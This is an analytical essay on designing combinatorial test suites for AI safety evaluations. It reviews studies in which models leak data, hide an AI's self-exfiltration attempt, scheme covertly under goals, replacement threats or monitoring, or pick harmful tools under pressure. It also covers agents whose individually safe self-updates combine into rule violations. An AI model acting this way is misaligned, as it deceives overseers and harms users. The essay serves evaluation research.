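Järviniemi and colleagues registered their main questions and methods in advance. They used 23 language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 11 environments. In one environment, an AI email assistant can leak details of an espionage operation to someone posing as a Department of Justice official. In another, an AI security analyst can fail to report that an AI tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. GPT-5 judged each transcript against a written description of the relevant behaviour and found that behaviour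 in 21% of samples overall.

The researchers use the name *strategic* for the six factors based on the instrumental convergence thesis, which are goal instruction, goal conflict, threat, oversight, efficacy and reasoning privacy. To compare them with the six non-strategic factors, they measured how much each set improved the fit over a model with no factors. If the improvement is A for the strategic set alone, B for the non-strategic set alone and C for all twelve, the strategic share is

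(A − B + C) / 2C.

This averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add once the others are already in the model. To use invented numbers, suppose the strategic factors alone give an improvement of 60, the others alone give 50, and both together give 100. The strategic factors then add 60 on their own and 50 after the others, which averages to 55, or 55% of the total improvement.

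The actual share for strategic factors was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. These figures cover 17 of the 23 models, as there was too little evidence for the other six. The researchers did not correct for the strategic factors having fewer terms (13 against 28), but they estimate that doing so would raise the strategic share slightly. They are unsure what to infer from the figure beyond that strategic factors play a significant part.

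The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, forbidding misaligned actions, and telling it to act independently or to consult. Where goal instructions and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. The name of the reasoning tag had very little effect, though "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" had a small effect in the most capable models, which may have learned to associate that tag with safety tests.

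Strategic factors did not become clearly more or less important in more capable models. Sensitivity to goal conflict did seem to grow, but this result depends heavily on one environment, in which a manager asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips and not sending it counts as misbehaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the manager to confirm first when there was one, which may have been a sensible precaution. When the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

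In an appendix, the researchers describe one exploratory check for interactions, which their additive model leaves out. They tested whether an action's effectiveness matters more when the AI has a goal, when nobody oversees it, or when it has particular instructions on how to reason. They found no significant interactions and did not investigate further. They expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to measure, and thought many would average out across models and environments.

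These are fair reasons for a study of average influences. A tester looking for a dangerous combination has more reason to continue, since averaging can hide an interaction that is strong in one model. In the institute's own results, more irrelevant material in the environment increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Interactions between two factors could differ between models in the same way, and an exploratory check with wide uncertainty can't rule this out.

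### Circular analysis

The institute's researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they changed them until the AI misbehaved, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. Adjusting environments this way is enough to show that an AI can misbehave, but it can distort any later measurement of why it does.

*Circular analysis* means using the same results to select a scenario and to draw conclusions from it. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the AI faces replacement, and the AI has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each run of every version. The tester runs each version ten times and keeps the one with the most failures, which will show about three by chance alone. The tester then removes the threat of replacement, runs that version ten more times and sees one failure. The threat seems to have tripled the rate of misbehaviour,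 though it had no effect.

Running the original version again with fresh samples would expose this error. If the versions really differ, a subtler error would remain. The tester chose wording that works well with the threat, so almost any later change, including removing the threat, is likely to make it less effective. A drop after removing the threat would therefore not show that the AI has a general drive to preserve itself.

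Järviniemi and colleagues tested modifications on randomly drawn configurations and kept the ones that raised misbehaviour on average, rather than in the configuration they thought most provocative. They also drew the AI models at random to avoid tuning an environment to one model. They think these precautions protect their comparisons between factors. Some risk remains because they sampled levels unequally. They saw the common levels more often while tuning, and may have favoured changes that worked with those levels. The precautions also do not make the environments typical of ordinary use.

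### Finding a few large interactions

If only a few interactions are large, a tester can find them without estimating every one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to explain why a language model gives a particular answer. It treats each part of one input as a two-level factor, either shown or hidden, and records how a score for the answer changes when different parts are hidden. The review "Her acting never fails to impress" contains an example of an interaction. The words "never" and "fails" each look negative, but together they make the review positive.

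The method treats the score as a sum of contributions, one for every combination of parts, and assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. The researchers then use aliasing deliberately, choosing sets of runs in which many contributions are added together, as in a half fraction. If only one contribution in a sum is large, the sum gives its size.

To find out which combination a measured effect belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain parts switched between shown and hidden. Each combination's contribution keeps or reverses its sign, depending on which parts it involves. In the bank agent example, the apparent effect of review went from −50 points in half A to +50 in half B. A real effect of review would have stayed the same, so the reversal points to the combination of Bob and the account. SPEX chooses which parts to switch using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering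 messages sent over noisy lines, so that the pattern of reversals identifies the combination.

SPEX needs about C · 2ᵇ · t · log n runs for n parts. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues set C to 3, b to 8 and t to 5, where t is roughly the largest number of parts in a combination that the method can identify. With these settings, 100 parts need around 20,000 runs, compared with some 79 million combinations of up to five parts. In one test with 128 sentences, SPEX correctly picked out the three that people had marked as necessary to answer the question. SPEX saves runs only when there are many factors. For twelve two-level factors, the same settings would take more than twice the 4,096 runs of a full factorial.

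Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when an interaction is large, its components tend to have large effects too. When they removed one part from an important combination, the remaining combination was also among the most important over 80% of the time. They therefore hide parts at random, fit a series of small decision trees to the scores, and read the interactions from the trees. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, about 200 contributions were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

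Both methods depend on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without it. The evidence for sparsity comes from parts of a single text or image, and the effects of deployment factors may be less sparse. Both methods also work with a numerical score for each run, so a tester who sees only whether the AI passed or failed will need repeated runs to estimate a rate for each configuration.

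ProxySPEX also requires that smaller combinations of the interacting conditions affect the outcome. The bank agent's failure meets this requirement, because authorising Bob raises the average failure rate from zero to 50%. The effect gets smaller as a failure depends on more conditions. If a failure needs five two-level conditions, each one raises the average rate from zero to only 6.25%.

Some failures don't show up in the average effect of any single factor. Suppose an agent fails whenever its instructions and its memory disagree about whether Bob is authorised. Changing either one alone causes the failure in half the cases and removes it in the other half, so neither has any effect on average. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that their decision trees do worse on interactions like this, where no smaller subset of the factors has an average effect.

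## How many conditions must coincide for a failure

The strength of a covering array should match the largest number of conditions that a failure is likely to need. Testers estimate this number from records of past failures, which software engineers have kept for more than two decades. For language models there are only a few experiments, most from 2026, and they measure different things.

### The software record

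Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied fault reports from a large distributed database at NASA and counted how many conditions had to hold for each fault to cause a failure. They set the result beside earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. This table gives the share of faults that needed no more than a given number of conditions:

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
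|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An array that covers every pair would have been sure to include the trigger for 97% of the medical-device faults, but for only 70% of the web-server faults. Covering every triple raises the lowest figure to 89%. According to NIST, nobody has since found a failure involving more than six factors.

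The record includes only faults that somebody found, and faults that need many conditions are harder to find. Suppose each condition holds in one use out of ten, independently of the others. A fault that needs two conditions then appears in one use out of 100, and a fault that needs six appears in one out of a million. After 10,000 uses, people will have met the two-condition fault about 100 times and will probably never have met the six-condition fault. The record could therefore understate the number of faults with high interaction orders, though a popular browser's many users partly offset this.

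A fault report can also leave out conditions that its writer did not notice. If a browser crashes on only one operating system and everyone who reports the crash uses that system, an analyst may count one condition too few.

### Agents that update themselves

The bank agent with Bob's access comes from a study of agents that revise their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they gain experience. Zhang and colleagues generated these updates with existing methods, without any attacker, and tested whether individually safe updates become unsafe when combined. All the agents ran on the language model Qwen3-32B.

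Each trial combined one user request with two updates to different parts of the agent. The researchers ran the request with neither update, with each one alone and with both, which is a full factorial experiment on two factors. They called a trial eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do its task with either update alone. An eligible trial counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates. The researchers also checked the agent's tool calls and their results for evidence that the two updates together caused the violation.

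The agent ran in all eight configurations of three updates. It had to pass with no updates, with each update alone and with every pair, so that a failure with all three could not come from a smaller combination.

| Test set | Updates combined | Trials | Eligible | Failures | Failures per eligible trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
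| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

In total, 43 failures needed two updates and 18 needed three. Testing each update separately is therefore not enough, and testing every pair can still miss failures. Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples out of 637, too few to analyse.

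The rates are much less informative, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system. The AgentDojo trials all use versions of one banking request, to calculate a refund. Every pair of updates combines the same tool update with either the one memory update or one of nine prompt updates, so there are only ten pairs. Each pair was tried on 60 versions of the request, so a single bad pair could account for all 22 failures. Agent Security Bench is more varied, with 47 ordinary tasks across ten professional roles, and its failure rate is about a ninth as high.

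### What selecting eligible cases does to the rates

The study's eligibility rule excludes every case in which one update is enough to cause a failure. That is right for proving that combinations matter, but its results can't be used to build a table like the one for software, because we don't know how many one-update failures there were for each failure that needed two.

The rule also changes the denominator. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures are 18.2% of eligible trials but 1.1% of all trials. The rate falls from 14.0% to 3.7% on AgentDojo and from 1.5% to 1.4% on Agent Security Bench. Agent-SafetyBench therefore has the highest rate of the three among eligible trials and the lowest among all trials. The rate among eligible trials suits a developer who has already approved each update separately and wants to know how often a pair will still fail. The rate among all trials is how often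 the researchers found such a failure, but it is incomplete because they did not count joint failures in the trials they excluded.

Agent Security Bench has so many eligible trials partly because of an earlier filter. The researchers generated 235 packages of updates and kept the 174 for which the test on the original task passed both without updates and with each update alone. They then tried these packages on other tasks.

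Similarly, AgentDojo's 14.0% for pairs and 10.9% for triples describe different populations, because a triple that contains a failing pair is not eligible. The fall therefore doesn't mean that failures needing three updates are nearly as common as failures needing two.

Random variation can also make a failure appear to need more conditions than it does. Suppose one update makes the agent misbehave in 20% of runs, regardless of the other updates, and the tester runs each configuration once. In 0.8 · 0.2 = 16% of trials, the agent will pass with that update alone and fail when a harmless second update is added. With two harmless updates, the agent will pass in the three smaller configurations that contain the harmful update and fail with all three updates in 0.8³ · 0.2 ≈ 10% of trials. Zhang and colleagues describe no repeated runs. Their reading of the tool calls helps somewhat, since it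 can show the agent using both updates, but only repeated runs would show how often the agent fails with one.

### SameFact: an experiment that measured interactions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions directly in *SameFact*. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a particular action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe. For example, a policy might permit the upload in one situation and forbid it in the other. The researchers define a model's *sensitivity* as the percentage of runs in which it takes the action when the action is safe, minus the percentage when the action is unsafe. A model that ignored the fact would score zero.

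They then varied the framing of the choice and the set of options on six models. Some prompts described the choice as a checkpoint, where the model only records a decision and nothing happens afterwards, while others asked the model to continue its work as usual. In some versions the model could only take the proposed action or stop, and in others it could also choose a different action.

| Model | Checkpoint, two options | Checkpoint, open | Ordinary, two options | Ordinary, open | Interaction (95% interval) |
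|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 (7.4 to 16.8) |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 (22.8 to 33.4) |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 (14.3 to 23.6) |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 (9.1 to 17.9) |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 (−27.9 to −20.4) |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 (10.4 to 21.6) |

The interaction is the effect of restricting the options under checkpoint framing minus its effect under ordinary framing. For Qwen, this is (68.3 − 49.2) − (49.2 − 42.2) = 12.1 percentage points.

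Averaged over the two sets of options, checkpoint framing raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. The effect of the options differed in direction between models. Under ordinary framing, letting Mistral choose other actions raised its sensitivity from 19.9 to 38.2, while the same change cut DeepSeek's from 42.1 to 9.7. The interaction between framing and options had opposite signs in these two models and differed by 52 points, so a tester could not have used Mistral's result to predict even the direction of DeepSeek's. Statistical tests indicate that the differences between models are very unlikely to be due to chance.

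Sensitivity is a difference between two rates, so when framing and options interact in their effect on it, the interaction involves three factors: framing, options and the safety fact. All six models therefore show a three-factor interaction of at least 12 points. This alone is a reason to doubt that pairs of factors are enough to predict a model's behaviour.

The interactions in SameFact describe how strongly conditions change a failure rate. They don't establish that failures in these models need three conditions, because a rate can depend on three factors even when the failure is easy to find with one. In a related measurement, where the models could choose any next action, GLM took the unsafe action in 98.3% of runs and DeepSeek in 89.2%. A tester would have found those failures with almost any unsafe example.

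Chen and colleagues also asked each model whether the action was safe. In 59.4% of the unsafe cases, GLM's answer was that it should not go ahead, but when it had to act, it almost always did. How the tester elicits a response is therefore also a factor, and using only one method can hide most of a problem.

### SchemeArena: separate effects

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. They wrote 400 scenarios and varied four factors in them:

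- whether the agent has a long-term goal;
- whether it is under pressure, such as a threat to replace it;
- whether the prompt contains no hint, a light hint or a detailed hint about how to pursue the goal;
- whether anyone monitors its actions, its actions and reasoning, or neither.

These factors have 2 · 2 · 3 · 3 = 36 configurations, and the researchers ran seven set-ups. Four of the seven cover every combination of the goal and pressure being present or absent. With neither, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A goal alone brought the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which the text gives figures. Adding pressure to a goal raised the rate only a little more.

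Ruan and colleagues report these effects separately and do not estimate an interaction between goal and pressure, although those four set-ups would allow it. The main comparison for oversight covers only agents that also received a light hint. Monitoring only the actions of these agents raised scheming by about five points in three models (o4-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). This comparison can't show whether the effect of monitoring depends on the hint.

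Selection raises the rates here too. The researchers first ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept it only if at least one of four models schemed. They warn against treating the rates as estimates for deployment.

The judge, another copy of Qwen3-32B, is also a problem. On cases that people had labelled too, it caught 100% of the scheming, 83.03% of the cases it called scheming really were, and its overall accuracy was also 83.03%. This combination is only possible if the judge called every case scheming, including the 17% that people considered clean. The lower rates without a goal show that it does not always do this, but the comparison with human labels provides no evidence that it can recognise clean behaviour. The large effect of a goal would probably survive a better judge, but differences of five points might not.

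Other experiments find that one factor can have a large effect. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) offered agents under pressure a safe tool that kept returning errors and a harmful one that would finish the task. Giving the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them, raised o4-mini's rate of choosing them from 15.8% to 59.3%.

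### Interactions between words

Some research on language models uses "interaction" and "order" differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, study why trivial changes to a prompt alter a model's answer. Their factors are the words of a question, each shown or hidden, much as in SPEX. The *order* of an interaction is the number of words in it.

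Their example is the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner. If v is the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer when it sees only certain words, the interaction of the two words is

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

For larger sets of words, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all the subsets in the same way. The interactions of all the sets of words add up exactly to the model's score. This follows from algebra and would hold for any scoring rule. Empirically, most of the interactions are close to zero.

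Qin and colleagues then made small changes to the format around the question, in one case changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer went from right to wrong. Across 50 models, low-order interactions were the most stable and high-order ones the least.

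The evidence doesn't show that failures in deployment have low order. "Low" here means up to a third of the words in the input, which includes sets of four words in a 12-word question and ten in a 30-word question. One deployment factor, such as a goal instruction, can add a whole paragraph to the prompt, while another can change a tool without altering the wording of the request. We also can't infer from the stability of an interaction how many conditions a failure needs. Testers can still learn from Qin and colleagues that formatting, which most input models leave out, can change the outcome of a test.

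### Whether low orders dominate

Most known software faults need only one or two conditions to occur. The same may be true of language model failures, since a goal or a misleading tool name can greatly change behaviour on its own. But none of these studies has counted the conditions behind each failure in a representative set, as the software research did. The UK institute's additive model cannot show how many conditions must coincide because it leaves out interactions.

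The number of conditions that must coincide for a failure has no known upper limit. Zhang and colleagues tested at most three updates together, so their tests could not have revealed a failure that requires four. Researchers testing systems that answer questions about pictures have reported failures at specific settings of four factors.

The count also depends on what the tester holds fixed. In each trial of the agent-update study, the user's request stays the same across configurations. If a pair of updates causes a failure only for certain requests, the request is a third condition, but the study's count is still two. An array that includes the request as a factor would need strength three to guarantee finding that failure, and strength four if the failure required three updates as well as certain requests.

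Language models fail with some probability, so the interaction order of a failure depends on the failure rate the tester will accept. For example, an agent might misbehave in 1% of runs normally, in 3% under either of two conditions alone, and in 9% under both. If the limit is 5%, only the combination exceeds it, and the failure has order two. If the limit is 2%, each condition exceeds it alone, and the order is one. If the limit is 10%, there is no failure to find. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo did not need to set such a limit, because a fault in their data either caused a failure under given conditions or did not.

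### Choosing a strength

The cost of each extra level of strength is easy to see in the UK study's twelve factors. The number of tests cannot be smaller than the number of level combinations of the t largest factors:

| Strength | Fewest tests possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 4 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 15,360 |
| 6 | 76,800 |

With the institute's budget of about 2,500 tests for each model in each environment, a tester could probably reach strength three but not strength four. Six-way coverage, which would have included every fault in the software table, would require merging levels.

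Strength two is a sensible minimum, because it needs only 64 tests and testing one update at a time would have missed the 43 pairwise failures. Where more tests are feasible, the 18 three-update failures and the SameFact interactions are good reasons to use strength three. There is little evidence either way on whether strength four or higher would be worthwhile.

A tester can choose different strengths for different factors. Strength three requires many tests in the UK model mostly because three factors have eight levels each, and one of these, the name of the reasoning tag, had very little effect. Covering all triples among the six smallest factors, five with two levels and one with three, takes fewer than 30 tests, so a 64-test array for pairs has ample room to include them.

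Such an array will usually contain most of these triples by chance. If three factors have two levels each, a random row has a one-in-eight chance of containing a particular combination of their levels. The chance that 64 random rows all miss it is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about one in 5,000. But for the three eight-level factors, 64 tests can contain at most 64 of the 512 combinations. Strength two therefore leaves its largest gaps among factors with many levels, and a tester who suspects an interaction there should either run the extra tests that higher strength requires or merge levels that are unlikely to behave differently.

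For agents that update themselves, memory, prompts and tools are natural candidates for testing at strength three, because each can change without anyone reviewing the others. With ten stored versions of each, there are 3 · 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine versions of two or three components. One new version of any component adds (1 + 10)² − 1 = 120 more, and testing has to resume after every update.

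Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent can have two updates without both affecting the same action. If the bank agent never looks up the new account while handling a request, a test with both updates will pass without having tried their combination. The tester should choose a request that makes the agent use both updates, and check in the record of its actions that it did.

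## Building a covering array

Mathematicians write a covering array of strength t as CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of tests, k the number of factors and v the number of symbols, one for each level. Most input models have factors with different numbers of levels, so *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024) also defines a *mixed-level* array, in which column i has vᵢ symbols. Testers want N to be as small as possible because each test requires at least one run of the AI.

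### How small an array can be

A strength-t covering array needs at least one row for each combination of levels of the t factors with the most levels. Adding factors with fewer levels doesn't change this lower bound, but can make it harder to reach.

Covering every pair of settings among k two-level factors takes at least four tests. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum as the smallest N for which k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n.

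| Tests | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most two-level factors | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 |

Twelve two-level factors therefore need only seven tests for pairs.

Six tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for ten on/off factors. Suppose every factor is on in exactly three tests. If two factors are never on together, each must be on exactly when the other is off. If the first is never on while the second is off, both must be on in the same three tests. So any two factors produce all four on/off combinations unless their settings are identical or opposite in every test. Six tests can be split into two halves in ten ways, and each split gives one factor. Eight tests can be split in 35 ways. The number of factors grows exponentially with the number of tests, so the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

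A calculation with random rows gives the same kind of growth for any t and v. A random row contains a given combination of t levels with probability v⁻ᵗ. After N random rows, the expected number of missing combinations is

C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.

Once the expected number of missed combinations falls below one, at least one set of N rows must cover every combination. This happens by the time N reaches t · vᵗ · ln(kv). For the device with 20 ten-level inputs, the formula gives about 1,060 tests to cover all pairs, and doubling the inputs to 40 adds only 139. The formula overestimates the number of tests needed, since the method that Kuhn and Reilly cite needs 180 for the 20 inputs.

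### IPOG, one factor at a time

*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues) describes an algorithm that builds the array column by column. It starts with every combination of levels of the first t factors. For each further factor, *horizontal growth* gives each existing row the level that covers the most missing combinations. *Vertical growth* then adds rows to cover any combinations that remain.

Their example has three two-level factors and one three-level factor, at strength three. The first three can stand for the bank agent's factors, and the fourth for whether a transfer is below, at or above the agent's limit. The first three factors give eight rows. The fourth adds 36 combinations to cover, because there are three ways to pick two of the earlier factors, four settings of each pair, and three levels of the fourth factor.

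| Test | Bob authorised | Account in memory | Human review | Amount | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | below | 3 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | at | 3 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | above | 3 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | below | 3 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | at | 3 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | above | 3 |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | below | 3 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | at | 3 |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | below | 3 |
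| 10 | no | yes | no | at | 3 |
| 11 | no | no | yes | above | 2 |
| 12 | yes | yes | no | above | 2 |
| 13 | either | no | no | above | 1 |
| 14 | either | yes | yes | above | 1 |

Horizontal growth fills in the amount for tests 1 to 8, starting with "below" in test 1. Test 1 already combines "below" with no authorisation and no account, so repeating it in test 2 would cover only two new combinations, and the algorithm picks "at" instead. In test 4 the algorithm returns to "below", because "at" would repeat a combination from test 2 and "above" would repeat one from test 3.

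Twelve combinations are now missing, and vertical growth goes through them one at a time. To cover Bob without the account and below the limit, the algorithm adds test 9 and leaves the review cell open. It then sets that cell to "yes", which covers two more missing combinations. In tests 13 and 14, Bob's cell is still open at the end, so the tester can fill it with whichever level seems more dangerous.

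The result has 14 tests, two more than the minimum of 3 · 2 · 2 = 12. The extra two come from how the algorithm broke ties. In test 3, "at" would have covered three new combinations, as many as the value chosen, and so would "below" in test 6. With those choices, "below" would appear in the four rows with an even number of yeses and "at" in the other four. Each set of four rows contains every pair of values for any two of the first three factors, so four more rows with "above" would complete the array.

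Vertical growth also added one more test than necessary. Three rows with "above" (no-no-no, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-no) could replace the four tests 11 to 14. *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) reports that ordering the missing combinations more carefully reduced the number of tests for many real systems.

Building by columns is useful when the input model changes. The slides *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* describe an early tool, PairTest, that can extend an existing set of tests after someone adds a factor. The tester still has to rerun any old test whose conditions have changed.

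### Greedy rows and algebraic formulas

Other tools build the array one row at a time. AETG, a 1997 tool, chooses each new test to cover as many uncovered combinations as it can, and Microsoft's free tool PICT also builds greedily by rows. Building by rows suits a tester who may run out of money, because the early tests cover the most new combinations. Lei and colleagues argue that building by columns takes less computation. Search methods such as simulated annealing start from an existing set of tests and keep altering it. They can find smaller arrays but typically take longer.

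An algebraic construction needs no search. For four factors with levels 0, 1 and 2, the array has one row for each of the nine combinations of a and b, where a and b are each 0, 1 or 2. The four columns contain the remainders of a, a + b, a + 2b and b after division by 3. The values in any two columns determine a and b, so every pair of values from those columns occurs in exactly one row. No array with fewer than nine rows can cover every pair.

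This formula requires every factor to have the same number of levels, and that number must be a power of a prime. Real input models rarely meet these conditions, but a tester can often build a larger array and then merge or split its columns.

### An array for the twelve factors

The factors that Järviniemi and colleagues used have 1,251 pairs of levels, and one test contains 66 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 64 tests, far more than the 19 you get by dividing 1,251 by 66 and rounding up.

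Choosing a and b from eight symbols gives 64 rows. The symbols are added and multiplied as elements of a finite field, where division by anything except zero works. Remainders after division by 8 don't form a field, because 2 · 4 leaves a remainder of 0, so division by 2 or 4 fails. The formula a + bx gives one column for each of the eight values of x, and b itself gives a ninth. Any two of these nine columns contain all 64 pairs of symbols.

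Three columns hold the eight-level factors unchanged. Four more hold the factors with six, five, five and three levels, after the tester merges some of the eight symbols. For example, two levels of the six-level factor get two symbols each and appear in 16 tests instead of eight, so the tester should choose the two levels that matter most. The last two columns hold the two-level factors. The eight symbols correspond to the eight settings of three on-off switches, so each of these columns splits into three two-level columns, giving six, of which five are needed. Merging and splitting lose no pairs, so 64 tests are sufficient as well as necessary.

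The sixth two-level column is free for a thirteenth factor, such as whether a security alert is written in a theatrical style. A tester can also delete columns without reducing coverage of the remaining factors, which helps in the spam-filter scenario, where two of the factors don't exist.

For strength three, the formula becomes a + bx + cx², with c as the ninth column. The values in any three columns determine a, b and c. The same merging and splitting works, because three switches from one column take all eight settings. Adding a cubic term gives strength four.

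| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound | Rows in this construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,251 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 17,367 | 512 | 512 |
| 4 | 157,764 | 3,072 | 4,096 |

The minimum for strength four lies somewhere between 3,072 and 4,096, since only three of the four largest factors have eight levels.

### Why 64 rows cannot measure every pairwise effect

A statistical model with all pairwise interactions has 776 numbers to estimate, and results from 64 configurations can determine at most 64 of them. Repeating each test many times makes the estimates of the 64 failure rates more precise but adds no configurations.

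Estimating the baseline, separate effects and interaction of just two eight-level factors, date and reasoning privacy, uses all 64 rows of the array, because there are 1 + 7 + 7 + 49 = 64 numbers to estimate. Each combination of a date and a privacy level occurs in exactly one row, so it is tested with only one set of levels for the other ten factors. If the AI fails in that row, the cause could be that pair, any of the other 65 pairs in the row, or a single level.

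The 512-row array is still too small to fit the full pairwise model. The 4,096-row array can separate all the pairwise effects in principle, though the tester would need enough runs to measure them. The array can therefore be far smaller if the tester only needs to find failures and not explain them.

### Constraints

Serra and colleagues show that forbidding combinations can make the smallest array larger or smaller. Their example has five on-off factors, which here can be human review, cloud storage, email, a web browser and network access for an agent. Without constraints, the minimum for pairs is six tests. If the browser cannot be on without the network, it is still six. If email also needs the network, five tests are enough:

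| Test | Human review | Cloud storage | Email | Browser | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | off | off | on | on |

If cloud storage also needs the network, the minimum returns to six tests. Test 3 must then have the network on, so no test has both review and network off. A sixth test with everything off covers that combination.

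Each rule removes a pair that the tests would otherwise have to cover, but it also restricts which columns can be used together. If the browser needs the network, the network must be on in more tests than the browser, so they can't each be on in exactly half the tests. Whether the rules reduce or increase the number of tests needed depends on how they connect the factors.

Serra and colleagues generated 300 random problems with 10 to 50 factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Among the problems their exact method could solve, up to ten forbidden pairs generally increased the minimum array size, while twenty or more sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Their work covers only two-level factors and pairwise coverage, so it doesn't give sizes for models like the UK institute's.

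Rules can also forbid pairs that nobody wrote down. If the browser needs the network, and the network is available only outside the test sandbox, the browser can't be turned on inside the sandbox. A tester should work out these forbidden pairs before building the array.

Some algorithms apply constraints while they build the array. NIST says that IPOG's support for constraints made the method practical for industry. An algebraic array doesn't account for constraints, so the tester has to repair it or change the input model. Suppose a tester using the twelve factors decides that a goal conflict makes no sense when the AI has no goal. In the 64-row array, 16 rows would contain that combination. The tester can instead replace the two factors with one that has three levels: no goal, a goal that agrees with the humans', and a goal that conflicts with it. That leaves eight factors with three or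 more levels and three with two, which fit exactly into the nine columns. The array still has 64 rows, and all of them can be run.

### Higher strength for chosen factors

A *variable-strength* array contains every combination of levels within each group of factors the tester lists. Kampel's definition allows groups of any size, so a tester can require all combinations of levels for every pair of factors, and also for a few factors thought to be dangerous together.

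In the UK model, goal instruction, goal conflict, oversight, efficacy and threat to the AI form a natural group. They are all the strategic factors except reasoning privacy. They have 2⁴ · 3 = 48 combinations, and the 64-row array can include all 48 without extra rows if the tester chooses the factors' columns well.

To do this, the tester writes each of the eight symbols as three binary digits. The three digits of column a set goal instruction, goal conflict and oversight, and the first digit of column b sets efficacy. Threat goes in column a + b, where addition compares the digits one by one and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each combination of the four two-level factors occurs in four rows, and in those rows the threat column contains either the four symbols that begin with 0 or the four that begin with 1. The tester only has to give each of the three threat levels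 at least one symbol from each set.

Adding reasoning privacy to the group would multiply its combinations by eight, to 384, and the array would need at least that many rows.

### When the order matters

In the arrays so far, all the conditions in a row hold at the same time, but some failures depend on which condition came first. In a study that Kampel describes, Fögen and Lichter examined 434 bug reports from a financial application and found 38 bugs that occurred only with a particular timing or order of events.

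A *sequence covering array* of strength t is a set of orderings in which any t events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For strength two, one ordering and its reverse are enough, however many events there are. Strength three requires at least six orderings, because three events have six possible orders.

In 2025, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, treating the four answer options as the events. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, of which they used six: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Together, these six contain each of the 24 ordered triples of options exactly once, with four triples in each ordering.

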